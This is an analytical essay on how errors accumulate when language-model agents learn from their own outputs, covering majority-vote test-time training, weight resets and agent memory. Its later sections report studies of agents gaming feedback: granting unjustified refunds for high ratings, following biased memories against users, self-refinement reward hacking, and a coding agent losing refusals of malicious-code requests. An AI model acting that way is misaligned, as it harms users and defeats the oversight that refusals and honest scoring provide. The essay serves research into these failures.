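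The assumption of a constant advantage was clearly wrong for the hint experiment, where copying could change from helping to hindering as the model learned arithmetic. Some parts of training may be more regular. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied 13 models and ten training methods and found that the main direction of change in the weights developed steadily enough to be extrapolated from early training. Using this extrapolation to skip ahead made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance. Whether unwanted traits are as predictable as reasoning performance is a separate question, and it would be useful to know the answer.

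The remaining assumption concerns transmission. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through ten generations in three lineages of models. The trait came from text about owls, and later generations inherited it through training data that contained only numbers. The share of responses expressing the trait fell from 56 per cent in the first generation to 21 per cent in the tenth, an average loss of about 10 per cent per generation, with larger losses early on. A measurement of the models' internal activity fell more slowly, and by two of three readings it was still more than half of the original model's level at the end. An estimate of transmission may therefore depend on whether the engineer measures a model's responses or its internal activity.

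Imperfect transmission can cancel selection. If a rare trait becomes k times as likely in each round and a fraction m of its copies lose it, the trait spreads only if k × (1 − m) is greater than 1. Suppose the trait is an error and 10 per cent of its copies lose it. If the selection criterion makes the error 1.5 times as likely in each round, it still spreads, because 1.5 × 0.9 is 1.35. If the criterion makes it only 1.05 times as likely, it dies out, because 1.05 × 0.9 is 0.945.

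### Five forecasts

Under these assumptions, the theory makes five predictions that experiments on agents could contradict. The table's last column shows whether Goodhart's law alone predicts the same thing.

| Forecast | What would count against it | Does it follow from Goodhart's law alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors accumulate only if they vary between attempts, correlate with the score and get passed on | Errors keep accumulating after an engineer removes any one of these conditions | Only the part about the score |
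| More samples do not cure a bias that the samples share | The model's most common wrong answer loses to the right one as the number of votes grows | Yes |
| The starting share of an error decides whether it takes over | Agents with the same criterion reach the same result from very different starting shares | No |
| Resetting the store removes the accumulated errors | The error rate stays high after the reset | No |
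| Selection cannot amplify an absent trait | An error that no earlier sample contained becomes common | No |

Under Goodhart's law, we should expect any flawed score to cause trouble, and more trouble the harder an agent selects on it. The law doesn't cover how common an error was at the start or where the agent keeps its results. If later experiments supported only the forecast about more samples, there would be little reason to prefer Campbell's theory to the simpler law.

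An engineer could test the first forecast by running four versions of the same agent: one unchanged, one that takes a single attempt per task, one with random scores and one that saves nothing. Only the unchanged version should accumulate errors consistently. Each version needs several runs because an error can still spread by luck when scores are random, as Geodesic's simulations of equally rewarded actions suggest.

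The third forecast applies when the criterion favours whatever is already common, or when the agent runs for only a few rounds. If one answer has a constant advantage and the agent runs for many rounds, that answer wins from almost any starting share, as in the example with an advantage of 1.5 per round. An engineer should work out which case applies before running the test, because otherwise either result could seem to confirm the theory.

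The forecast about resetting is almost obvious for written notes, since deleting a note deletes the mistake in it. How quickly the errors return is more informative. If the model, tasks and criterion have not changed, the errors should return at about the same speed as before. A reset could also fail for a practical reason, for example if the agent had copied its mistakes into documents it later rereads.

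In the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that no answer had could not spread, so the claim about absent traits is exactly true there. For a language model, "absent" can only mean too rare to turn up. Each run of the hint experiment produced 12,800 responses, so a trait that occurs once in 10,000 responses would have had a 72 per cent chance of appearing at least once, and one that occurs once in a million about a 1 per cent chance.

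Even so, this is probably the least secure of the five. All of a model's outputs depend on the same weights, so rewarding one response can make a related response more likely before anybody has sampled it. A model might also combine familiar steps into an unfamiliar strategy. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) examines this possibility in an artificial setting where the pretraining data are known exactly, and concludes that RL post-training does build such strategies. An error could be absent even though all of its parts are common, so an engineer who wants to rule it out would have to look for the parts as well.

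## Keeping results in the weights: learning from a majority vote

An agent can keep what it selects by changing its model's weights, so that the chosen answer becomes more likely next time. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model trains on questions that have no answer key, and its answers earn a reward when they match the majority vote among them. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and reported large gains in accuracy, but later studies found that on some problems training replaced right answers with wrong ones. An engineer can count every answer before and after training, so TTRL is well suited to testing the forecasts about shared mistakes and starting shares.

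### How TTRL works

One round of TTRL on a question has five steps:

1. The model answers the question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most common one. This becomes the pseudo-label, which the rest of the round treats as correct.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training algorithm takes 32 of the responses and adjusts the weights, making those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
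5. The updated model goes on to other questions and later returns to this one, when it votes again.

If all 32 rewards are equal, the fourth step changes nothing, because no response is better than average. Zuo and colleagues went through the 500 competition problems of MATH-500 ten times and the 30 harder problems of AIME 2024 80 times. The table shows the average accuracy of three of their models before and after training. AMC is another set of competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four answer options each.

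| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Zuo and colleagues found that a model trained on its own majority votes can become more accurate than its original vote. On AMC, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original 16-sample vote. A model that only learned to repeat its original majority answers should end up about as accurate as that vote, but the votes themselves improved during training, presumably because all the questions share the same weights and practice on one can help with another. On MATH-500, learning from votes worked almost as well as learning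 from the true answers.

Some of this improvement may have little to do with mathematics. For most models, Zuo and colleagues cut off responses at 3,072 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They trained the smaller Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. On the easiest level, its responses shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 620, and its accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 per cent. Before training, it had done worse on this level than on the middle one, where it scored 36.3 per cent. A lack of mathematical ability would not easily explain that, but it would make sense if many responses hit the limit before reaching a usable answer. A vote selects against such responses whatever the question is, because they rarely match the majority answer. Finishing on time would then have spread by hitchhiking on the reward, like the word "clearly" in the earlier example, except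 that this habit was useful.

The Qwen models may also have had an advantage. An earlier experiment found that their mathematics scores can rise even with random rewards, so almost any reward might have strengthened the same tendencies. Llama-3.1-8B, which is from a different family, gained an average of about 8 points across the four benchmarks, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 24.

Gains were generally smallest on GPQA, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse. We expected votes to go wrong more often when a question has few possible answers, and the GPQA results fit this. They are weak evidence, though, because GPQA tests science and a model trained for mathematics may not know the answers.

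### Lucky rewards

TTRL improved accuracy on AIME 2024 even though the initial vote was right on only 37 per cent of the problems. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits". The model's most common answer made up only 16.6 per cent of its responses, so even when that answer was wrong, most of the wrong responses differed from it and correctly received no reward. As a result, 92 per cent of the rewards were right.

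That figure makes the rewards look more useful than they are. When the pseudo-label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, and the only correct rewards are zeros, which don't show the model what to answer instead. When the wrong answers cluster, most of the zeros are wrong too. In the example with eight answers to the question about multiples of 6 or 15, the model gives 221 five times, the correct 199 twice and 232 once, so the only correct reward is the zero for 232.

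In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the rewards throughout a training run on MATH-500. They found that 94.67 per cent of the rewards were correct in the first 15 updates and 94.21 per cent in the last 15. By then, 82 per cent of the mistakes were rewards for wrong answers. The share of correct rewards is therefore a poor guide to whether training is going well. The votes may still have improved, because lucky zeros disappear as a model's answers converge, and losing them lowers the share of correct rewards.

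### What more votes can fix

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can be wrong. The model's most probable answer, which would win with unlimited samples, may be wrong, which they call population-majority bias. Or the most probable answer may lose by chance in a limited sample, which they call finite-rollout variation.

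Suppose a question has two possible answers, each sample is right with probability p, and the agent takes an odd number of votes, m. The chance that the less probable answer wins is at most

exp(−2m(p − ½)²)

With 257 votes and p = 0.6, the exponent is −2 × 257 × 0.01 = −5.14, so the vote is wrong at most 0.6 per cent of the time. With p = 0.4, by the same calculation, it is wrong at least 99.4 per cent of the time. The actual error rates are more extreme than these bounds, and the table gives them for several numbers of votes.

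| Votes | Wrong result if 60% of samples are right | Wrong result if 40% of samples are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% |
| 257 | 0.05% | 99.95% |

Taking more votes removes chance errors, but if the agent's most common answer is wrong, it also makes that answer more likely to win. In that case a small vote is better, because it sometimes picks the right answer. The prediction that more samples do not cure a bias they share is therefore a mathematical fact here, as long as the model stays the same between votes. The prediction also follows from Goodhart's law, so it doesn't favour Campbell's theory over that simpler one.

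The agent sees a split of roughly 60 to 40 in both columns of the table, so it can't tell which one applies. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent generally cannot detect a wrong majority without outside information. Their training method therefore addresses only chance errors. It updates more cautiously when the vote is close, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons across models and benchmarks. If a misconception won nearly every vote, the method would still make a full-strength update.

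### How a small lead becomes permanent

The effect of many rounds is easiest to follow in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the right answer's share of the samples. The log-odds are zero when p is one half. Suppose there are two possible answers, the vote always picks the more probable one, and each round adds 0.5 to the winner's log-odds, which multiplies its odds by about 1.65. A right answer with a 45 per cent share starts at −0.20 and falls to −2.70 after five rounds, a share of about 6 per cent. If it starts with 55 per cent, it rises from 0.20 to 2.70, a share of about 94 per cent.

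| Rounds | Right answer starts at 45% | Right answer starts at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 23% | 77% |
| 3 | 15% | 85% |
| 5 | 6% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

After 15 rounds, the answer that started at 45 per cent has a share of about 0.05 per cent. With this lock-in, even a perfect checker would rarely find the answer, because a batch of 64 samples would contain it only about 3 per cent of the time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same growth of a popular wrong answer, and stops it by having a tool check the answers before the vote.

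An agent can learn the right answer by chance if the question starts close to the boundary. With 65 votes and a 45 per cent share, the right answer wins the first vote about 21 per cent of the time. That would raise its share to 57 per cent, and later votes would then tend to favour it. Two runs of the same agent could therefore settle on different answers to the same question, though this would happen less often with larger votes.

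Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove a more general version for a model that is trained on a single question with exact updates and rewarded for agreeing with itself. If training does too little to keep the answers varied, almost every starting point leads to the answer that was most common at the start. This supports the forecast that an error's starting share decides whether it takes over, at least when the model trains on only one question.

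In their theory, exploration is anything in training that keeps the answers spread out. It acts like mutation in biology, and under some conditions their equation is the same as one biologists already used for selection with mutation. Enough exploration prevents any answer from taking over, while the result of an intermediate amount depends on how large a share the leading answer already has. For a question with ten possible answers, the strength of exploration needed to prevent a takeover rises from 0.10 when all ten are equally common to 0.28 when one of them has half the samples, so a takeover is easiest to prevent early on.

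However, exploration that treats all answers alike can't change their ranking, so it can keep 199 among the samples while 221 remains the most common answer. When Hwang and Hwang ran TTRL on MATH-500 with an added bonus for rare answers, more problems had at least one right answer among 32 samples, but the accuracy of a single sample fell. The bonus would therefore help an agent that can choose well among its samples, but not one that gives its first answer.

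### Following each problem through training

Average accuracy can hide lock-in, because a model may improve on some problems while it loses others. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window*, therefore tracked every problem separately, using three models and four benchmarks. For each problem, they compared the share of right responses at the start of training with the share at the end. A problem counts as degraded if the share started at 50 per cent or more and fell by over 20 points, and as learned if it started below 15 per cent and ended at 50 per cent or more. These are the results for MATH-500:

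| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Problems degraded | Problems learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

On the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58 per cent of the votes early in training but almost none by the final third. Lin and colleagues call the early period the correct-answer extinction window. They found that the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next is a warning sign, and measuring it requires no answer key. This flip rate rises while answers are competing and then drops as one of them takes over, before accuracy visibly declines.

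The figures for Llama are inconsistent, though. More than half the problems degraded, losing 63 points on average. Another 36.4 per cent stayed wrong throughout, and only 2.8 per cent stayed reliably right. Even if every problem had the highest final accuracy these figures allow, the average would be about 44 per cent, well below the 52.1 per cent in the table. The two sets of numbers must describe different stages of training or different ways of sampling. Llama's accuracy may have peaked at 52.1 per cent and then fallen, in which case the damage would soon have shown up in the average.

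The problems classed as "degraded" are a more serious difficulty for the theory. By definition, at least half the responses to them were right over the first three checkpoints, so no wrong answer had a majority. According to the lock-in calculation, the right answers should have become more common. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems damages performance on easier ones, which is possible because all the problems share the same weights. If so, an error's starting share on a question is not enough to predict what happens to that question. The comparison between models fits the lock-in calculation better, since Qwen3-4B had the right answer in the lead on most problems and lost very few of them.

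### Whether the models learned anything

Lin and colleagues conclude that the gains from TTRL are "largely an illusion of learning". They classify 0.7 per cent of all the problems they summarise as learned and 21.6 per cent as degraded. In their view, training mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

This is hard to reconcile with the rise in Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over the four benchmarks, from 19.3 to 57.6 per cent. Part of the explanation is the narrow definition of "learned". A problem that goes from 20 to 95 per cent doesn't count because it started above 15 per cent, and Lin and colleagues classify it as "marginal stable".

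Lin and colleagues average each problem's initial accuracy over the first three checkpoints, so any improvement before or during that period raises it. They count 74.4 per cent of Qwen3-4B's problems as reliably right from the start, which requires an initial accuracy of at least 70 per cent on each. Those problems alone would bring the average across all problems to at least 52 per cent. The untrained model scored 52.9 per cent on MATH-500, which would mean it got almost none of the remaining problems right, so it had very probably improved by the time the measurement began.

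AIME 2025 is a clearer case. Before TTRL, Qwen3-4B averaged 1.8 per cent on the 30 problems, so it can have solved at most three of them 15 per cent of the time or more. After TTRL, it averaged 33.3 per cent, the equivalent of solving ten problems. At least seven of those ten must have come from problems it had previously solved less than 15 per cent of the time.

So the model clearly learned something, but it may not have been mathematics. Lin and colleagues also limited responses to 3,072 tokens, and learning to finish within that limit could raise the model's score on problems it already knew how to solve. Retesting the untrained model with a much higher limit would help to separate the two explanations.

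### Protecting right answers from the vote

Lin and colleagues propose a repair called TTRL-Guard, which uses no true answers. While the winning answer to a problem keeps changing, TTRL-Guard reduces the rewards on that problem and gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the responses. Once the winning answer to a contested problem stops changing, TTRL-Guard skips most further updates on that problem.

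On MATH-500, the share of Llama's problems that declined, including those with smaller losses, fell from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent, and the share that were reliably right throughout rose from 2.8 to 32.0 per cent. Average accuracy over the four benchmarks improved less:

| Model | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6% | 59.7% |

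The largest relative gain was 54 per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025. Its score rose from 15.6 to 24.1 per cent, or between two and three more of the 30 problems. Skipping updates alone raised Llama's average from 24.1 to 26.8 per cent, which supports the first forecast's claim that errors accumulate only if the agent passes them on. Rewarding answers that lost the vote is riskier, because the reward goes to wrong answers as readily as to right ones, and accuracy fell when Lin and colleagues made it too strong.

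Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, try to find correct minority answers by using more information than the final answers. They observe that scattered errors do TTRL little harm, while clustered errors can win the vote and become more common. Their method links responses that give the same answer, with stronger links when the reasoning is similar and the model was confident. It then finds the group of responses that support each other most by applying the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how successful types spread.

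This group can differ from the majority, but a minority needs a large advantage to win. If 24 responses share a wrong answer and 8 share the right one, the links among the 8 must be (24 − 1)/(8 − 1), or about 3.3, times as strong. Greater confidence in right answers lowers this requirement. With the difference in confidence that Mehrish and Vascon measured, the smaller group could win even if its responses were no more similar to each other than the majority's.

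Over 42 combinations of models and benchmarks, their method raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, against 20.4 for ordinary voting. Using only similarity or only confidence was about as good as voting. The combination sometimes did worse than voting. On GPQA, for example, Qwen3-8B reached 37.4 per cent with the combination and 42.0 with voting. The method relies on the model being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, which often won't be the case when runs share a misconception. All the runs that subtract the multiples of 6 × 15 use the same reasoning, and the model may be quite sure of it, so this method could well choose 221 too.

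Shen and colleagues accept that some outside information is necessary. They train a second model, called a rectifier, on a separate set of questions with known answers, focusing on popular wrong answers and unpopular right ones. During TTRL, the rectifier checks the most common answer. If it rejects that answer, it may check the second most common. If it accepts neither, no response earns a reward.

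Suppose that 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, 10 are right, and the other 4 each give a different wrong answer. An ordinary vote makes the 18 more likely and the 10 less likely. If the rectifier rejects the shared wrong answer and accepts the right one, the update does the opposite. When Shen and colleagues applied both methods to the same 92,160 responses, the rectifier reduced the number of incorrect rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. It rewarded far fewer wrong answers but withheld rewards from more right ones.

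The rectifier gave higher accuracy than plain TTRL in all nine combinations tested. The improvement was less than one point for a Qwen model on MATH-500 and between four and five points for another on AIME 2024. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rectifier also raised coverage, the share of problems with a right answer anywhere among 32 samples. On MATH-500, coverage was 67.0 per cent after plain TTRL, 86.0 per cent with the rectifier, and 91.6 per cent with true answers as rewards. The loop was otherwise the same, so the criterion caused most of the lost coverage, as the first forecast implies.

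### Longer training

TTRL usually trains on a small set of questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used almost the same method on much larger sets, so the model had new questions to vote on for hundreds of updates. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, accuracy at first rose as quickly as in a run trained with the true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the run with true answers continued to improve.

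The model's agreement with itself rose sharply just as its accuracy fell. Its responses had become almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward from the vote, since a model that always gives one answer always agrees with itself. This failure differs from locking in 221 on a counting question, because here the winning answer has nothing to do with the problem.

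Shafayat and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They think the model quickly settled on one answer to each problem, after which all the rewards were equal and training had no further effect. A small set of questions may therefore limit the damage, although any wrong answers the model had settled on would remain.

They found several ways to delay or prevent the collapse. One was to stop training at the best moment, which they could identify using true answers for only 1 per cent of the DAPO problems. Another was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, selected by how strongly the original model agreed with itself. A third, the most informative for the theory, was to take all the pseudo-labels from the original model and never update them. Many of those labels were wrong, but training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy.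 Giving one answer to every question no longer earned a high reward, because the labels did not change with the model. This supports the first forecast, since the error stopped accumulating once it no longer earned a high score.

The collapse could still be consistent with the forecast that selection cannot amplify an absent trait, because the original model may have had a rare habit of giving the same answer to different questions, however unlikely that seems. Each update used 16 questions with 32 responses each, so the model had produced 256,000 responses by the 500th update. A habit that appears once in 100,000 responses would have had a 92 per cent chance of appearing by then. To test the forecast, researchers would have to search the early responses for the answer that later took over.

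Accuracy may collapse even without a wrong vote. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report that it also drops abruptly late in training when rewards come from an automatic check against the true answer. They observed this with two model families and five training methods. They attribute the drop to training that concentrates on a single way of solving problems until the model can no longer use the others. A method that kept several strategies in use remained stable.

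These results count against the first forecast if it covers errors of every kind, because an accurate score shouldn't favour wrong answers. We could restrict the forecast to errors that the score favours, but then it would be true by definition. A better reply is that relying on one strategy may itself have earned rewards for a while, as copying hints did in the experiment on hitchhiking. An engineer could check this by measuring, before accuracy falls, whether responses that use the dominant strategy earn higher rewards than the rest.

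### Resetting the weights

Researchers in image recognition encountered a similar collapse several years before TTRL. A classifier trained on clear photographs does badly on images taken in fog or snow, so they let it keep adapting to new images without labels. An influential method called Tent changes some of the weights to reduce the entropy of the classifier's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread probability over the possible labels. Like a majority vote, this strengthens the current favourite, making the classifier more confident in the label it already rates most probable. Tent isn't a full case of blind variation, because it doesn't sample several attempts.

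Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million images in which the distortion gradually changed from one kind to another. On the streams of medium difficulty, six of the seven methods that kept updating the weights were less accurate than a classifier that never adapted. Press and colleagues then reset the classifier to its original weights after every 1,000 updates, a method they named RDumb. The table compares RDumb with some of the other methods, and its averages cover five benchmarks.

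| Method | What it carries forward | Accuracy on medium streams | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 17.3% | 20.5% |
| Batch statistics only | Nothing | 27.9% | 28.9% |
| Tent | All its updates | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| ETA | All its updates | 1.1% | 25.8% |
| EATA | Updates that stay close to the original weights | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| RDumb | Updates since the last reset | 38.9% | 37.9% |

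The comparison between ETA and RDumb is the most useful, because RDumb uses essentially the same learning rule and adds resets. On the medium streams, ETA scored 1.1 per cent and RDumb scored 38.9 per cent, which strongly supports the forecast that resetting the store removes accumulated errors. The method in the second row adjusts to each batch of images separately and saves nothing. It didn't collapse either, as we would expect from the first forecast.

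Resets have drawbacks, and later methods have improved on RDumb. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that accuracy drops sharply after each reset, because the classifier also loses the useful things it learned, and that someone has to choose the interval between resets. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the classifier only when its predictions start to drift, and reports accuracy 2 to 3 points higher than with fixed intervals. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports fewer errors than RDumb at every reset frequency it tested.

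Resets worked for these classifiers because adaptation helped at first and did harm only later. A language model whose majority answer is 221 from the first round has no early period when adaptation helps on that question. Returning it to its original weights would bring back 199 as a minority answer, and the next few votes would probably remove it again.

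## Keeping results in memory and tools

An agent can also keep what it selects without changing its model's weights. After a task, it saves the question and what it did, often only if the attempt scored well. When a similar question arrives, a search program finds the closest records and puts them in the prompt as examples, which the model imitates. An agent that counted 221 multiples of 6 or 15 could repeat its mistake this way. If its saved working is retrieved for a question about 10 and 15, the agent could subtract the multiples of 150 instead of the multiples of 30.

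The search compares questions, so it can return a record whose answer was wrong. In the Price equation, a record's weight depends on whether the agent saves it and on how many later questions resemble the one in it. Transmission depends on how faithfully the model copies what it reads.

### Copying past attempts

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. One of the three agents they tested answered questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on networked devices. Each started with 100 or 180 records in memory, and the researchers varied what it could add. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

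| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the agents became clearly worse when they saved every attempt, even though no score had favoured the errors. A bad record leads to a bad attempt, which the agent also saves. Xiong and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the driving agent's stored paths with correct ones while retrieving the same examples, which improved performance at once. The gap between the original and corrected versions grew over time when the agent saved everything or relied on the language model's approval.

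Copying alone was enough here, which counts against the first forecast unless it covers only errors that the score favours.

The approving model was very lenient. On hospital records, it approved about 1,780 new memory entries while the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the approved entries must have been wrong. The agent still did almost twice as well as with its original memory. In driving, the same kind of approval made the agent do worse than adding nothing, probably because its original memory held correct examples. Whether a flawed criterion helps therefore depends partly on what is already in memory.

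### The refund habit

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied what happens when the saved attempts are ones that earned good feedback. They use "misevolution" to mean an agent's self-improvement that causes unintended harm. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of three successes and three failures, followed by a new request.

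In the service cases, the memory also showed how often each action had succeeded, meaning it had earned a customer satisfaction score of at least 90. If refunds had earned high scores, the agent might offer one to a customer who had not asked for it. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured someone who had been shot and suggested breathing deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, took the action that had succeeded in the past, against the interests of users or other stakeholders, in more than 60 per cent of cases. Without the memory, none of the seven models ever did so.

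The refund habit results from using the customer's rating as the criterion when the target is a fair outcome for both the customer and the company. A scorer that checked whether each refund was justified would have marked the bad ones as failures, so the memory would not have stored them as successes. However, Shao and colleagues wrote these histories by hand, so the 40 cases show that models follow a biased record but don't show how often an agent would produce one itself.

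The zero without memory may also be an underestimate. Shao and colleagues asked the judging model whether memory of earlier interactions had led the agent to an inappropriate decision, and a judge would naturally answer no for an agent without memory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models on 40 cases in the same four fields. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses. The last column shows the results with an added prompt meant to make the agent more careful.

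| Field | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

In sales, 10 of the 11 models behaved unsafely in 40 to 80 per cent of cases even without a memory, so the history explains only part of the unsafe behaviour there, but it explains nearly all of it in service and medicine. The other model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any field with or without memory, so a model can have a biased history in memory without following it.

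To see whether an agent would build such a history itself, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service. A language model played the customers and rated the agent's replies, and every ten rounds the researchers tested the agent on ten requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

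The habit spread only after the agent had tried it and been rewarded, which fits the prediction that selection cannot amplify an absent trait. It may have spread so abruptly because the memory showed success rates. An action that worked the one time it was tried has a success rate of 100 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for an explanation that satisfied 30 customers out of 40.

If so, the timing is largely luck. Suppose the agent has a 2 per cent chance per round of granting a bad refund that earns a high rating. The average wait for such a refund is 50 rounds, but about 13 per cent of runs would reach round 100 without one. An engineer therefore can't estimate from a single simulation how long an agent is likely to stay safe.

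The researchers also made some of the feedback much worse than real feedback. Their published instructions for one simulated customer were to give a high rating only if a salesperson lied about a drone. Real customers presumably reward honesty at least some of the time.

### How much biased feedback adds

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, come closer to separating the effect of a bad score from the effect of copying. They gave nine models memories that mixed correct and misleading records, then asked the models for advice or set them tasks that involved tools. Each case had three rounds of related questions, and the agent saved its answer after each round. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about careful answers.

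| Type of case | Feedback | Unsafe in round 1 | Unsafe in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | None | 76% | 75% |
| Advice | Biased | 76% | 86% |
| Tool tasks | None | 76% | 84% |
| Tool tasks | Biased | 75% | 90% |

These figures are averages across the nine models. They don't match the benchmark's own summary, which gives an overall first-round figure of 71.6 per cent with feedback. Without feedback, the advice got no worse over three rounds, even though the agents saved their own unsafe answers. Biased feedback added about ten percentage points by the third round. This is better evidence than the refund simulation that the criterion matters, because both groups answered the same questions and started with the same memories.

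The rise in the unsafe share on tool tasks without feedback probably has another cause. When Xie and colleagues removed Qwen3-32B's memory, its unsafe share still rose from 78 to 89 per cent, almost exactly as it had with memory. The later tasks may have been harder. Memory clearly mattered in the advice cases, where removing it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's third-round figure from 55 to 21 per cent. However, most of this harm comes from misleading records that the researchers planted, so selection by feedback explains only the extra ten points or so.

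### A scorer that reads the same history

In these experiments, the customers' standards stayed the same while the agent's memory changed. An older experiment shows that a store can also change the scorer. In iterative self-refinement, a single model writes a draft, comments on it, scores it, and then revises it. The store is the model's context window (the text it can read at one time), which holds the earlier drafts and comments.

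Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tried this on 23 college application essays. GPT-3.5 revised each essay five times, acting as both author and judge. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The judge and the human readers agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but the human scores for style, detail and depth stalled or fell.

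The researchers also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the earlier drafts, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. So the model could judge the essays reasonably well, but its scores rose when it was given the earlier drafts. When the author and judge were given the same number of earlier drafts, the gap between the judge's scores and the human readers' scores was large. The gap was no longer statistically significant when one of them was given more drafts than the other, even though that meant more text in total. GPT-4 had the same problem to a lesser degree.

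Campbell's theory fits this case badly for the reasons Gabora gave: the author never chooses among competing drafts, and the criterion changes along the way. Drifting criteria also matter for newer agents that judge their own work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a test recording every update an agent makes can still miss drift, because the criterion that selects the updates may also have changed. A simple safeguard is to have a copy of the original scorer, with no access to the agent's memory, rate some of the same work.

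### Lost refusals

Shao and colleagues also found a large drop in refusals that selection doesn't seem to explain. They let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarise the strategies that had helped. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 159 (99.4 per cent) without the summaries and 87 (54.4 per cent) with them, and successful attacks rose from one to 33.

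The software problems were harmless, so the agent hardly ever had a reason to refuse one. If no attempt is a refusal, refusing can't correlate with the score, and the selection term of the Price equation is zero. Replacing the criterion with a perfect scorer gives the same result, because correct solutions to harmless problems would still have entered the memory and the refusals would probably still have disappeared.

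The weights did not change, and the model refuses again once somebody removes the notes, so this is not forgetting in the usual sense either. Something in the longer prompt must make the model more willing to act. Along with the notes, Shao and colleagues added an instruction to use strategies from previous successful tasks. The cause could be the notes, the instruction or the extra length, which they did not test separately.

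Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks on websites and in simulated homes, then tested them on harmful requests. On one set of web requests, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37 to 51 per cent with the saved experience. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38 per cent, so the added length did not explain the rise. Four other models showed the same pattern, and retrieving more records at a time made GPT-4o less safe.

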